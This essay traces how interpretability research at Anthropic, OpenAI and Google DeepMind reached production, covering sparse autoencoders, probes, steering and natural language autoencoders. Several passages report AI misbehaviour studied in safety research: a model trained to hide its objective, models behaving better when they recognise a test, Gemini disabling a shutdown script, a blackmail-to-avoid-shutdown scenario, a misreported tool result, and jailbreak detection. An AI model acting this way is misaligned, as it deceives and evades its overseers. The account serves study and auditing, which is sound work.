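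Dragan also led the team's parent organization. It included Gemini Safety, which worked on safety training for the current Gemini models, and Voices of All in Alignment, which studied how to reflect different values and viewpoints. Google DeepMind therefore had interpretability and part of its alignment fine-tuning under the same manager, a closer link than any documented at Anthropic or at OpenAI before May 2024. The post does not cover the people who trained Gemini to be useful and pleasant, or their managers.

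Members of the AGI Safety & Alignment team saw no sharp line between their work and Gemini Safety's. For example, Alex Turner, who helped develop activation steering, continued to work on it on the Gemini Safety team. But the AGI Safety & Alignment team did not want to concentrate on current products. One member guessed that doing only practical safety work would slow AGI safety research by about a factor of ten, because most practical work had little to do with problems such as misalignment. The same person thought some practical work was worthwhile because it could reveal unexpected problems and give researchers experience applying their ideas. By July 2026, the team was focusing more on "landing things in production", according to *A Summary of Recent Work (July 2026)* (Shah and Farquhar, 2026).

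The largest 2024 project by Google DeepMind's interpretability researchers was Gemma Scope, a collection of SAEs for Gemma 2, a family of models whose weights anyone can download. It has more than 400 SAEs, with over 30 million features, and covers every layer and sublayer of the 2-billion and 9-billion-parameter versions. The company chose these versions because they were small enough for academics to use but large enough to behave in interesting ways. Gemma Scope was meant to enable more ambitious research outside the companies, so academics' use of it would not show that it had helped anyone train Gemini.

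The table summarizes the arrangements, with the kind of source at the start of each entry.

| | Anthropic | OpenAI, until May 2024 | Google DeepMind, August 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Reporting line** | Job advertisements: a research lead and a manager in partnership; no public record of the executive above them | Company announcement and interview: interpretability under Leike and Sutskever; ChatGPT training in other teams | Staff post: interpretability and Gemini Safety both under Dragan |
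| **Staff** | Company post: 18 in interpretability in June 2024; close work with Alignment | Interview: about 20 in all of Superalignment; probably over 100 on practical alignment | Staff comments: 30–50 in AGI Safety & Alignment; no sharp line with Gemini Safety |
| **Tools** | Company post: its own pipeline for activations and SAEs | Software release: Transformer Debugger, for small models | Staff post: Gemma Scope, for openly available models |
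| **Release process** | Company post: research plans tied to the Responsible Scaling Policy | Company announcement: checks planned for a future AI researcher | Staff post: dangerous-capability tests on Gemini; no interpretability test |

By the end of 2024, none of the three companies had publicly reported using an SAE to train or monitor a released model. This includes Google DeepMind, where the two kinds of team shared a manager, which suggests that a common manager is not enough to bring interpretability into production.

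Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety and interpretability researchers were part of one team, with the same leaders, and were equally separate from Gemini's post-training staff. But the Frontier Safety researchers' methods reached the release process first. They regularly ran their tests on Gemini models and published the results for Gemini 1.0 and 1.5. These tests measure what a model can do, which is much easier to report and act on than a list of features. This suggests that the type of method mattered more than the reporting line. In a December 2025 interview, as summarized by Wiblin, Shah argued that for safety work in general, implementing the work amid an AI company's competing demands is harder than deciding what to do.

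### Why sparse autoencoders needed their own software

The two kinds of team also used different software, partly because they needed different data. RLHF software computes activations but can discard them after calculating each adjustment to the model's weights. It has to keep mostly text, scores and new versions of the model.

Training an SAE does not change the model's weights. Researchers run text through a finished model and save the activations, which they have to shuffle before training the SAE on them. Activations from neighbouring tokens tend to be related because the tokens come from the same text, so an SAE trained on them in their original order could learn patterns that reflect only that order.

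Shuffling is easy until the data no longer fits in one computer's memory. By the time of *Towards Monosemanticity*, the 2023 study of a one-layer transformer, Anthropic had 100 billion data points of about one kilobyte each, or 100 terabytes. The same number of tokens stored as text, at around four bytes each, would take up 0.4 terabytes. For a larger model with 10,000 activations per token and two bytes per activation, 100 billion tokens would fill two petabytes, twenty times as much as the one-layer model's data.

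Anthropic's first solution split the shuffle among $K$ jobs. Every job read the entire dataset but wrote only its own $1/K$ of the shuffled output. With 100 jobs, the computers would have to read 100 terabytes 100 times. The procedure took hours at first and later took days.

The engineers replaced it with a method that works in several passes. Each of $N$ jobs reads a different $1/N$ of the data, shuffles it and divides it among $K$ files. The first files from all the jobs together make up the first $1/K$ of the final dataset, though their contents still need shuffling. This leaves $K$ smaller shuffles, and the engineers repeat the process until each piece fits in memory. If a job can hold 100 gigabytes and writes 100 files, two passes are enough for 10 terabytes and three for a petabyte. The computers would therefore read the 100-terabyte dataset three times instead of 100.

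Researchers then have to find out what the features mean. For each feature, Anthropic's software searched 100 million tokens for those that activated it most strongly and collected a random sample of weaker examples. It also calculated how the feature responded to the surrounding text, so that people could read each example in context. This was another large computing job because there were millions of features. Anthropic expected engineering to be one of the main bottlenecks in interpretability, and its researchers often switched between experiments and infrastructure.

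Google DeepMind faced similar demands. For Gemma Scope, it saved about 20 pebibytes of activations, roughly 200 times the size of the dataset Anthropic described, and used about 15% as much computation as was needed to train the 9-billion-parameter Gemma 2.

These differences give the two teams a technical reason to have separate software, whoever they report to. A post-training team has little use for petabytes of shuffled activations, while an interpretability team can train an SAE without a reward model. In 2022, Anthropic retrained its RLHF assistant about once a week, and each retraining changes the activations an SAE has to describe. If preparing the data takes days, the SAE may be out of date before it is ready. Sharing code would not remove that delay, but it could make activations easier to read during a training run.

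### Millions of features in Claude and GPT-4

In May 2024 Anthropic showed that SAEs could work on a commercial model. *Scaling Monosemanticity* (Templeton, Conerly and colleagues, 2024) describes three SAEs for the middle layer of Claude 3 Sonnet, with about 1, 4 and 34 million features. On average, fewer than 300 features were active per token. Some features responded to the same idea in different languages and in images. Others responded to deception, dangerous content or flaws in code, which made it plausible that SAEs could help with safety.

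The dictionaries were far from complete. About 65% of the features in the largest one were "dead", meaning they never became active in a sample of ten million tokens, which left about 12 million in use. The SAEs left up to 35% of the variance in the activations unexplained. Claude could name every London borough, but the researchers found features for only about 60% of them. They also cautioned that a feature related to deception does not show that a model is deceptive, since a model needs to represent deception just to understand a story about it.

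Anthropic published this work 11 weeks after it released Claude 3 Sonnet. The researchers had access to a production model, but they studied the finished version, and nothing in the paper suggests that their findings affected the model's training or release.

OpenAI published a similar result for GPT-4 in June. In *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*, Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2024) trained an SAE with 16 million features on activations from 40 billion tokens. Sutskever, Leike and Wu were co-authors, though Sutskever and Leike had already left OpenAI.

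The team used a different way to keep the number of active features small. With the usual penalty on active features, researchers have to adjust its strength by trial and error. Gao and colleagues instead kept only the $k$ largest feature values for each token:

$$z = \text{TopK}\big(W_{\text{enc}}(h - b)\big), \qquad \hat{h} = W_{\text{dec}}\,z + b$$

Here $h$ is the list of activations, $\hat{h}$ is the SAE's reconstruction of it, $b$ is a learned offset, and $W_{\text{enc}}$ and $W_{\text{dec}}$ are the weights that convert activations into features and back. TopK keeps the $k$ largest feature values and sets the rest to zero, so researchers can choose the number of active features directly. With $k = 2$, feature values of $(0.8,\ 0.1,\ 0.5,\ 0.2)$ become $(0.8,\ 0,\ 0.5,\ 0)$.

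To measure what the SAE had missed, the team replaced GPT-4's activations with the SAE's reconstruction of them. GPT-4 then predicted text about as well as a model trained with a tenth of the computation. That loss would be too large for a product, but a company could use the SAE for monitoring without it, because the original activations can still pass through the model unchanged. The more relevant problem for monitoring was that many features were still hard to interpret. OpenAI suggested that a full map of the concepts in a leading model might need billions or trillions of features.

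Google DeepMind worked on the same trade-off between accurate reconstruction and few active features. Its two new designs, Gated SAEs and JumpReLU SAEs, improved reconstruction for a given number of active features. In blinded tests, people found the new features no harder to interpret than the old ones. These tests did not involve a task that a production team needed to do.

### Golden Gate Claude

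On 23 May 2024 Anthropic publicly demonstrated one of these features by releasing Golden Gate Claude, a version of Claude 3 Sonnet that turned almost every conversation to San Francisco's Golden Gate Bridge. When asked how to spend ten dollars, it recommended driving across the bridge and paying the toll. The model was available for about a day.

The researchers had found a feature that responded to mentions and pictures of the bridge. They then held it at a high value $c$ while the model wrote its answer, whatever the conversation was about. If the feature's normal value is $f$ and its direction is $d$, this changes the activations to

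$$h' = h + (c - f)\,d$$

This is steering with a strength that adjusts to keep the feature constant. For the paper, the researchers held the bridge feature at ten times its highest normal value, and Claude claimed to be the bridge. In the earlier example with three activations, raising the weapons feature from 0.8 to 8 would change $(0.8,\ 0.2,\ 0.4)$ to $(8,\ 0.2,\ 4)$ and leave the question feature at 0.2.

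Golden Gate Claude required no fine-tuning or special instructions in the prompt. It showed that the feature affected Claude's behaviour and was not merely correlated with it. It also showed that Anthropic's teams and software could work together to run an intervention from its interpretability research in a public chatbot, at least for a short demonstration.

The demonstration was still far from a production method. Anthropic wanted to show people what its interpretability research could do, and the appeal was that the model kept bringing up the bridge. A developer who wanted to reduce deception or harmful advice would need to do so without changing the model's other behaviour, and would have to show that steering did this better than a prompt or ordinary fine-tuning.

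## 2024–2025: interpretability methods tested against simpler ones

Golden Gate Claude did not show whether turning up an SAE feature works better than asking the model to talk about the bridge. *AxBench* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025) compared about a dozen methods on 500 concepts and found that prompting steered models better than SAEs did. Two months later, Google DeepMind's interpretability researchers reported that their SAEs had done worse than linear probes at detecting harmful requests. Both results matter for team structure because a post-training team has no reason to adopt a method that does worse than one it already has.

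### AxBench

Wu and colleagues, most of them at Stanford, worked with the 2-billion- and 9-billion-parameter versions of Gemma 2, for which Google DeepMind had released the Gemma Scope SAEs. They took the concepts from language models' descriptions of the SAEs' features, so every concept had a feature that was supposed to represent it. For each concept they assembled 144 example answers, half with the concept and half without. Most of the rival methods learned from these examples, but the standard SAE method did not use them.

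The detection test measured how well a method identified passages containing the concept. To make this harder, some passages without the concept used a related word in a different sense. The score, AUROC, is the probability that a passage with the concept gets a higher rating than one without it, so 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect.

In the steering test, the model answered everyday instructions while the method pushed it towards the concept. Another language model then gave each answer 0, 1 or 2 points for how well it worked in the concept ($c$), how well it followed the instruction ($i$) and how fluent it was ($f$). The final score is the harmonic mean of the three:

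$$\text{score} = \frac{3}{1/c + 1/i + 1/f}$$

An answer that gets full marks for the concept and fluency but only partly follows the instruction scores $3/(0.5 + 1 + 0.5) = 1.5$. An answer that ignores the instruction scores zero, however often it mentions the concept, so Golden Gate Claude would lose points on this measure.

The table gives averages over two layers in each of the two models.

| Method | How it works | Detection (0–1) | Steering (0–2) |
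|---|---|---|---|
| Prompting | Describes the concept to a model in words | 0.929 | 0.894 |
| LoRA | Fine-tunes a small set of added weights | not tested | 0.615 |
| ReFT-r1 | Learns one direction for both detection and steering | 0.938 | 0.543 |
| Difference in means | Subtracts the average activations without the concept from those with it | 0.942 | 0.239 |
| SAE, feature chosen by its description | Uses the feature's direction | 0.695 | 0.165 |
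| SAE, feature chosen with labelled examples | Uses the feature's direction | 0.917 | 0.157 |
| Linear probe | Uses the direction that best separates the examples | 0.940 | 0.098 |

Prompting steered more than five times as well as the SAE. Its lead was wider in the larger model, which followed prompts better, and this suggests that SAE steering may also compare poorly in models the size of Claude or Gemini. Wu and colleagues' own method, ReFT-r1, was the only steering method that came close to fine-tuning.

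Methods that were good at detection were not always good at steering. The linear probe was among the best at detection but nearly the worst at steering. Using labelled examples to choose the SAE feature raised the feature's detection score from 0.695 to 0.917 but did not improve steering. A company could therefore have good reason to use a direction to monitor a model but not to change the model's behaviour.

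Wu and colleagues say that the SAEs' poor scores on AxBench partly reflect the automatic descriptions of their features, which tended to name particular words and miss more abstract ideas. Prompting also had an advantage because developers train these models to follow prompts. But post-training teams work with such models, so they would still need SAE steering to beat prompting.

### Harmful requests and unfamiliar jailbreaks

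Google DeepMind's test was closer to a task that a company needs done. In March 2025, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues published *Negative Results for SAEs On Downstream Tasks*, which examined whether SAEs help detect users seeking harmful assistance. Some of these users add a jailbreak, which is text designed to get past a model's refusals.

The team expected SAEs to do well when the test data differed from the training data. A linear probe uses every activation in a layer, so it can pick up accidental patterns in its training examples. A probe that uses only a few meaningful SAE features is less likely to do this, so it should work better on jailbreaks that weren't in its training data.

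Smith and colleagues trained probes on layer 20 of the 9-billion-parameter Gemma 2. The 4,046 training examples combined harmful and harmless requests from two public collections. The team added four kinds of jailbreak to some of the harmful requests, and made other prompts look harmful when they were not, for instance by asking only how many words a harmful text contained. The 3,850 examples in the shifted test set came from other collections and included two new jailbreaks and two new kinds of harmless prompt that looked harmful, such as a request to repeat a harmful text in capitals.

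The linear probe was almost perfect, with an AUROC of 1.0 on the training data and on held-out data of the same kind, and 0.999 on the shifted data. A probe that used a single SAE feature couldn't fit the training set. SAE probes with around 20 features fitted the training set and did well on similar data, but they did noticeably worse on the shifted data, where the team had expected them to outperform the linear probe. Further training of the SAEs on chat data closed about half the gap.

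The SAEs had discarded useful information, which was part of the problem. A linear probe trained on the SAE's reconstruction of the activations lost almost nothing on familiar data but 0.048 on the shifted set. The team also considered that harmful intent might not be a combination of a few simple concepts, in which case even a perfect SAE would not isolate it.

SAEs did help find flaws in the data. One of the features that best separated the harmful from the harmless examples seemed to respond to question marks, and the researchers realized that only the harmless examples contained questions. They removed this and other accidental differences before the final comparison. They note that the linear probe also benefited from the cleaning and might otherwise have learned the same differences. But other researchers had found such problems with simpler tools.

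Smith and colleagues did not think their result, from one experiment on one model, was enough to justify changing direction, but several other results agreed with it. *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues, 2025) found that probes on SAE features rarely beat ordinary probes across a wide range of datasets, and did so mainly when many of the labels were wrong. Apollo Research, an AI safety organization, found that linear probes beat SAE probes at detecting deception. Anthropic researchers had reported that SAE features were slightly better for detecting biology-related misuse, because the researchers could take each feature's highest value anywhere in the prompt. Kantamneni and colleagues matched that kind of gain with a better-designed ordinary probe.

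The Google DeepMind team then gave basic SAE research a lower priority, though it still expected SAEs to be useful in some situations, such as finding the cause of a strange behaviour. It was also surprised by how well the plain probes worked, and suggested using them to monitor leading models because they need little compute. Google DeepMind later did this with Gemini.

### Results that favour SAEs

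Later studies closed part of the gap between SAEs and the simpler methods that had outperformed them in AxBench. Arad, Mueller and Belinkov (2025), in *SAEs Are Good for Steering*, argued that researchers had been choosing the wrong features. Some features respond to a concept in the text that the model reads, while others push the model to write about it, and few do both. Amplifying a feature that responded to the word "primary" made the model write "school" over and over. Amplifying a feature for hair, which hardly responded to the word itself, produced a fluent sentence about a girl's messy hair.

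The researchers gave each feature an output score by amplifying it once after the words "In my experience," and measuring how likely the expected words became. Keeping only features that scored at least 0.1 raised SAE steering scores on the larger Gemma model to 0.546 in one layer and 0.470 in the other. AxBench had reported 0.191 and 0.140 for SAEs, and 0.602 and 0.580 for LoRA. Selection explains only part of the improvement, since the SAEs in this study scored 0.293 and 0.387 without it. The filter also drops concepts whose features steer badly, so it doesn't help a developer who needs one of those concepts.

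In *Steering LLMs?*, Jørgensen and Hansen (2026) replaced the automatic descriptions with tags that people had given their own posts on Stack Exchange, a group of question-and-answer websites. They looked for features active in posts with a given tag, such as "baseball", and tuned the steering strength separately for each feature. SAE steering then scored close to LoRA but still below prompting. Jørgensen and Hansen doubt SAE steering's value in production because they regard steering as a controlled way of damaging the model.

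Choosing features well still seems to be an unsolved problem. *Does higher interpretability imply better utility?* (2025) describes a gap between how easily people can understand a feature and how well it steers a model. According to *Enhancing SAE-based Steering via Neighbor Integrated Feature Selection* (2026), steering improves when researchers combine similar features instead of relying on statistical selection alone. AxBench understated what SAEs can do, but a company can still change its chatbot's behavior more effectively with a written instruction than with SAEs.

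### Google DeepMind's change of course

On 1 December 2025 the Google DeepMind team announced that it had stopped aiming to reverse-engineer whole networks. It would now take a "pragmatic" approach, choosing problems for their importance to AGI safety and using whatever method worked.

Each project should have a North Star, a goal that would help AGI go well if researchers achieved it. Because the systems that worry the team most don't exist yet, researchers also need a proxy task, a measurable task on current models that tracks progress towards the goal. If the North Star is catching a model that secretly works against its developers, a proxy task might be uncovering a hidden goal that other researchers have trained into a model. The team still welcomes exploratory work, but recommends limiting it, often to about two weeks, and then testing whether the insight helps with a real task.

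The team also recommended that researchers start with the simplest method, and gave the example of an experiment in which Gemini 2.5 Pro sometimes disabled a script that would shut it down before it finished a set of mathematics problems. This could have been a sign of self-preservation. The researchers first read the model's written reasoning, which suggested that two conflicting instructions had confused it. When they stated in the prompt that shutdown took priority, the model always complied, so they didn't need a white-box method.

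The team gave several reasons for the change. Models had begun to show behaviour that safety researchers had previously only imagined, which gave the team more urgent things to study. Complete reverse-engineering still looked far off, but partial understanding had already proved useful, as when Anthropic used steering in its audit of Claude Sonnet 4.5. Despite the effort the field had put into SAEs, they had not beaten simple steering vectors in that audit.

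The team also criticized how it had measured progress on SAEs, which it had spent much of 2024 working on. It had scored them on how accurately they reconstructed activations with few active features. Nobody knew how much accuracy a useful SAE needed, so a better score was little evidence of what the SAE could do. The team thought it had learned far more from tasks such as detecting harmful requests. It still valued SAEs for finding things that nobody had thought to look for, including signs that a model represents whether it can recall facts about a person. It also mentioned a counterexample to its case, a detector of personal information that worked better with SAE features except on purely English text.

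In the announcement, the team denied that it was saying this because it needed to prove itself useful to Google. It said that it had a lot of autonomy to pursue long-term impact and that people outside AI companies had argued for much the same approach. Outsiders can't check how much autonomy the team has. But the negative results had appeared nine months earlier, and academics had independently reached similar ones, so the case against SAEs doesn't depend on the team's motives.

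The team did not make usefulness to Google's products its main goal either. It distinguished its proxy tasks from "applied interpretability", where practical use is the objective. In a companion post, Google DeepMind still welcomed applied projects and suggested judging them by whether real users, or at least people who are not interpretability researchers, use the results.

### The case for ambition

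Leo Gao, who had led OpenAI's work on SAEs for GPT-4, defended the older goal of fully understanding how neural networks work in *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability* (2025), a post that gives his own view, not OpenAI's. He argues that outward behaviour may not distinguish between competing explanations, for instance when a model might be scheming. He compares mechanistic understanding to a debugger, which lets a programmer look inside a running program instead of guessing from what it prints. He also expects future systems to differ from current ones, and argues that a researcher who knows why a safety method works is more likely to predict when it will fail.

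Gao pointed to *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025), which he and colleagues at OpenAI had published a few weeks earlier. Researchers use SAEs to untangle a model after training. Gao's group instead trained small transformers on Python code while forcing most of their weights to be zero, so that each neuron had only a few connections. In the sparsest models, about one weight in a thousand was nonzero.

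The researchers then gave the models simple tasks and removed every part that a task did not need. One task was to close a quotation with the same kind of mark, single or double, that had opened it. The remaining circuit was small enough to follow by hand. One neuron detects that a quotation mark is present, and another registers which kind it is. An attention component later finds the opening mark and copies its kind to the end of the text, where the model writes the matching one. Switching off the rest of the network did not ruin the model's performance on the task, but deleting the circuit did. On average, the circuits were about 16 times smaller than those in ordinary models that predicted text equally well.

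A weight-sparse model needs roughly 100 to 1,000 times as much computation as an ordinary model of the same ability. Larger models improved the trade-off between ability and interpretability, but the group had not managed to keep circuits understandable beyond tens of millions of non-zero weights. It also had early results from linking a sparse model to an existing ordinary one, which might help explain the ordinary model without replacing it. Anthropic's SoLU researchers had expected companies to resist a far smaller loss of efficiency. Reorganizing teams would not make a company train its main product with a hundred times the computation, so for now weight-sparse models are useful only for research.

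Richard Ngo, a researcher who has worked at both DeepMind and OpenAI, objected more broadly to Google DeepMind's announcement. He doubted that Newton or Darwin could have said in advance what their discoveries would be good for, and thought that requiring researchers to do so steers them away from important science. Rohin Shah of Google DeepMind answered that the vast majority of progress comes from less fundamental work. The team had partly conceded Ngo's point, since its members disagreed about how much curiosity-driven research to do and wanted some of the field to continue it.

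Another critic questioned whether results from proxy tasks on today's models are a good guide to future ones. A researcher can sometimes get a model to reveal a secret by writing the first words of its confession and letting it continue. A more capable model may recognize the trick, so a simple method that outperforms a white-box method now could become less effective later, while the white-box method might keep working. This seems to me the most serious objection to judging interpretability by current comparisons, though it gives a production team little reason to adopt the weaker method now.

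### Did distance from production delay the comparison?

These results weaken the structural explanation for why SAEs were not adopted. At Google DeepMind, the same manager oversaw interpretability and Gemini's safety training, so an SAE that beat a linear probe would have faced few organizational barriers. The SAE did worse, and the probe went into production. This fits the prediction that a method with weak results will not be adopted, wherever its team sits in the organization. The fit is imperfect because SAEs, though poor at detection and steering, were useful for exploring data and models, and an auditor might want them for that.

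Organizational structure could still have delayed the discovery that SAEs were weak. *Towards Monosemanticity* appeared in October 2023, AxBench in January 2025 and the Google DeepMind report in March 2025. In the meantime, Google DeepMind built the whole Gemma Scope collection. A team responsible for a misuse filter would probably have asked from the start whether an SAE beat the simplest available classifier. As far as the public record shows, no such team relied on the interpretability team's work, and the interpretability team used measures of success that only SAE researchers cared about. Human feedback researchers had been comparing their models with simpler ones since 2020.

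The backgrounds of the people who made the comparisons are evidence against this account. Wu and colleagues were mostly at a university, further from any released chatbot than Google DeepMind's researchers were. Senthooran Rajamanoharan and Neel Nanda, two members of the Google DeepMind team, were also among the five people who wrote *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, and nothing in either study suggests that a product team had asked for it. The academics needed a good set of SAEs for a capable open model, which Google DeepMind released as Gemma Scope in August 2024. AxBench followed five months later.

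Enthusiasm for SAEs may be a simpler explanation for the delay. *Takeaways from our recent work on SAE probing* reports that promising results repeatedly misled the researchers during their work on *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*. Each time they worked hard on a simpler alternative, the SAE's advantage disappeared, which discouraged them because they "really wanted SAEs to win". This can happen in any team, but contact with production might have helped by involving someone who didn't care which method won.

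Anthropic's record also suggests that distance between the teams was at most part of the cause. In 2024, before AxBench appeared, its researchers tested whether SAE features could help detect misuse and reduce social bias. The results were mixed and inconclusive.

Google DeepMind's own account suggests that organizational structure could matter more for methods that change training. Its companion post warns that using a model's internals during training would require a significant change to standard training software, so a method would probably need to be very successful before anyone used it in production. The method would also have to beat the "extremely strong baseline" of getting better data.

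## 2025–2026: interpretability in release audits and incident investigations

An interpretability method that is worse than prompting at changing a model can still help auditors, who want to know why a model behaved as it did and often don't know what to look for. Anthropic brought interpretability into its release process for this kind of audit, to check models that other teams had almost finished training.

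### A model with a hidden objective

*Auditing language models for hidden objectives* (Marks, Treutlein and colleagues, March 2025) tested whether auditors could find an objective deliberately hidden in a model. Anthropic researchers trained a version of Claude 3.5 Haiku to do whatever it believed reward models would score highly, even if users would not want it. This behavior exaggerates a real weakness of RLHF.

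*Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026), a later study that reused the model, describes two stages of training. In the first, the model learned to predict text that included invented documents about a fictional paper from Oxford. The fictional paper listed 52 preferences that all reward models supposedly share, such as chocolate in recipes and answers that avoid sending users to a doctor. In the second stage, supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement learning taught the model to act on 47 of these preferences and to conceal why. The researchers held back the other five to test whether the model had learned the general objective or only a list of habits.

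Four teams then investigated the model without knowing its objective. Three found it, using SAEs, searches of the training data and attempts to make the model reveal its objective. The fourth team, which could only prompt the model, failed. Since this team had neither the model's weights nor its training data, the result does not show which of the two mattered more.

Later experiments suggest that the auditors' success depended on the SAE's training data. When Anthropic researchers repeated the exercise with AI agents as auditors, the agents could succeed with an SAE trained on the same data as the model, but not with one whose training data lacked the invented documents. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues worried that the SAEs might work mainly as a complicated search engine for incriminating text. If so, auditors would need the training teams' data as well as the finished model, and an audit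 might depend on those teams more than it first appears.

Interpretability researchers, such as Trenton Bricken, who co-wrote *Towards Monosemanticity*, worked on the experiment with alignment researchers, such as Samuel Marks and Evan Hubinger. Together they could train a research model in the same ways as a commercial one and examine its activations. The experiment therefore combined training and interpretability work, though on a model that was not intended for users.

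### Claude Sonnet 4.5 and the problem of recognized tests

For release audits, a more immediate problem than hidden objectives was that a model may behave better when it realizes it is being tested. In September 2025 Anthropic called the new Claude Sonnet 4.5 its "most aligned" model so far. But the model was also much better than its predecessors at recognizing tests, according to Transformer's *Claude Mythos knows when it's breaking the rules*. This made its good test results weaker evidence of how it would behave outside tests.

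For the Sonnet 4.5 system card, interpretability researchers looked for directions in the model's activations that represented the idea of being in a test. They then reran the tests while using steering to weaken those directions. The model misbehaved more often in some tests, which suggested that part of its good behaviour had depended on recognizing that it was being tested. Behavioural tests alone could not easily have shown this, because researchers can't simply tell a model to stop recognizing tests.

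Steering can also disrupt a model in unrelated ways, so an increase in misbehaviour does not reliably show what the model would do outside a test. Transformer reports that Anthropic's researchers concluded that the awareness was not malicious, reasoning that people also behave better when they think someone is watching. The audit affected how much confidence readers could place in the behavioural results, but there is no public sign that it affected Anthropic's decision to release the model.

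### Turning activations into text

Anthropic's next tool was much easier for an auditor to use. A natural language autoencoder (NLA) translates activations into ordinary sentences. It consists of two language models, both of which start as copies of the model under study. The first, the activation verbalizer (AV), receives the activations $h$ for one token and writes an explanation $z$ of up to about 500 tokens. The second, the activation reconstructor (AR), sees only this explanation and tries to recover the original activations. Training minimizes the average squared error:

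$$\mathcal{L} = \mathbb{E}\left[\lVert h - \text{AR}(z)\rVert^2\right], \qquad z \sim \text{AV}(\cdot \mid h)$$

The researchers report the result as the fraction of variance explained:

$$\text{FVE} = 1 - \frac{\mathcal{L}}{\mathbb{E}\left[\lVert h - \bar{h}\rVert^2\right]}$$

Here $\bar{h}$ is the average activation. If guessing the average every time gives an error of 0.50 and the NLA's error is 0.15, the FVE is 0.7, where 1 is a perfect reconstruction.

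The reconstructor learns by supervised training, since the right answer, $h$, is known. The explanation has no right answer, so the verbalizer learns by reinforcement learning and gets a higher reward the closer the reconstruction is to $h$. A KL penalty keeps its writing from drifting too far. This is much like the last stage of RLHF, but the reward is for accurate reconstruction instead of human approval.

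Untrained copies produce nonsense because they have never received activations as input. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore first fine-tuned both copies on summaries by Claude Opus 4.5, which they had asked to imagine what a language model would be "thinking about" as it read a passage. This fine-tuning brought the FVE to 0.3–0.4, and reinforcement learning raised it to 0.6–0.8.

The objective doesn't require the text to mean what it appears to mean, so the two models could have developed a private code in which, for example, paragraph order carried information. To check, the researchers shuffled the explanations' bullet points, paraphrased the text and translated it into French. The reconstructions became only slightly worse, so most of the information seems to be in the words' plain meaning.

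NLAs also made the technical work of interpretability and post-training teams more similar. SAEs had needed separate software, but training an NLA means running reinforcement learning on language models, which post-training teams do routinely. The NLA paper was co-written by people with experience in both fields, including Jeff Wu, who had helped create InstructGPT at OpenAI, and Dan Mossing, who had done interpretability research there. The models they studied still came from other teams at the company, and the paper thanks Anthropic's Pretraining and Finetuning teams for training them.

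### Why Claude answered in Russian

The most useful result for a post-training team came from the audit of Claude Opus 4.6. Early versions of the model sometimes answered English questions in Russian, Arabic or another language. In one such conversation, the user mentioned vodka, but the word didn't seem to cause the Russian reply. The NLA's explanations referred to Russian before "vodka" appeared, and the model still answered in Russian when researchers replaced the word with "champagne".

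In five conversations, each with a different language, the explanations mentioned the language the model would eventually use long before it wrote anything in it, and hardly mentioned other foreign languages. This made the researchers suspect that someone had translated prompts in the fine-tuning data into English but left the answers in the original language. They looked for such examples and found them.

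Behavioural testing had already detected the problem, since the strange answers were visible to anyone. The NLA's output pointed to a possible cause that was specific enough to check against the data. This is the clearest public case of a release audit leading to the discovery of a fault in training, though Anthropic has not said how much data it removed or whether removing it stopped the behaviour.

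In the same audit, researchers also reinterpreted an apparent lie by Opus 4.6. They gave the model a sum whose answer was 491 and a calculation tool rigged to return 492. The model reported 491 and did not mention the conflict. According to the NLA's explanations, the model had worked out the answer before calling the tool, and signs of deception appeared only at the token where it misreported the result. The researchers interpreted this as the model registering a discrepancy, not planning to deceive. They then confirmed this explanation using attribution graphs, which estimate how SAE features affect a particular answer, and found that the model relied more on its earlier calculation than on the tool's output.

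### How often models suspect a test

The researchers used NLAs to estimate how often Opus 4.6 suspected it was being tested without saying so. From each conversation they picked 50 random tokens in the model's responses, generated an explanation for each, and had another model check whether the explanation referred to an evaluation. If even one did, they counted the conversation as one in which Opus 4.6 suspected a test. Two of the researchers checked 186 explanations by hand and agreed with the automatic grader 97% of the time.

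Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) reports that NLA explanations indicated test awareness on 26% of the problems in SWE-bench Verified, a coding benchmark, and in 16% of runs of a test of destructive actions during coding. The model never voiced suspicion in the destructive-action test. In ordinary conversations from users who had allowed Anthropic to train on their data, the explanations indicated test awareness less than 1% of the time. NLA-measured awareness exceeded 5% on ten of 16 evaluations, and on seven of those ten the model never mentioned being tested.

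Even a small error rate could inflate these percentages. If the grader wrongly flagged one explanation in a thousand, and the errors were independent, about 5% of conversations would contain a false alarm among their 50 tokens. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues call the one-in-50 rule arbitrary and recommend using the figures only to compare tests or conditions. The percentages also combine different kinds of awareness. Some explanations named a famous benchmark, but recognizing a benchmark by its format is much less worrying than suspecting that a safety test is a trap.

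The comparisons are more convincing than the percentages. NLA-measured awareness rose on all six evaluations when researchers steered Opus 4.6 towards the idea of a test, and fell when they steered away from it. Rewriting prompts to look more like real requests did not increase it on any of 11 evaluations, though some of the differences were too small to be strong evidence. A measure unrelated to the model's evaluation awareness would be unlikely to follow this pattern.

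In a simulated company where the model could blackmail an engineer to avoid being shut down, however, Opus 4.6 expressed suspicion in writing more often than the NLA detected it. The 50 tokens came from responses thousands of tokens long, and even tokens next to the written suspicion could produce explanations that did not mention it. An auditor who relied on the NLA instead of reading the model's written reasoning would have missed some of the most obvious evidence.

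### Invented explanations

NLA explanations also include false claims. Given a passage about Korean historical records, the verbalizer named a specific source that did not appear in the passage. Its claims about a text's theme were generally true more often than those about names or quotations. Claims that recurred at neighbouring tokens were also more reliable than isolated ones. The rate of false claims stayed about the same throughout training, even as the explanations became more informative.

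Auditors can catch an invented quotation by checking the original text, but they have no such check for an invented motive. The verbalizer is a language model and could infer things that the activations do not contain, for instance by completing a familiar story about an AI that resents being tested. Its initial training may have encouraged this, because a model wrote the example summaries by imagining another model's thoughts. A linear probe has much less room for invention because it only computes a weighted sum of activations.

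The best protection against a mistaken explanation is a second method that could prove it wrong. In one experiment, the system prompt rewarded even numbers while the user asked for an odd one, and Opus 4.6 usually chose an even number. Researchers edited the NLA's explanation so that it described even numbers as penalized, converted both versions back into activations and steered the model along the difference. The model then gave odd numbers more often than it did when steered in a random direction. This suggests the explanation had captured something that influenced the answer, but the behaviour was fragile and the researchers could not reproduce it through Anthropic's public interface.

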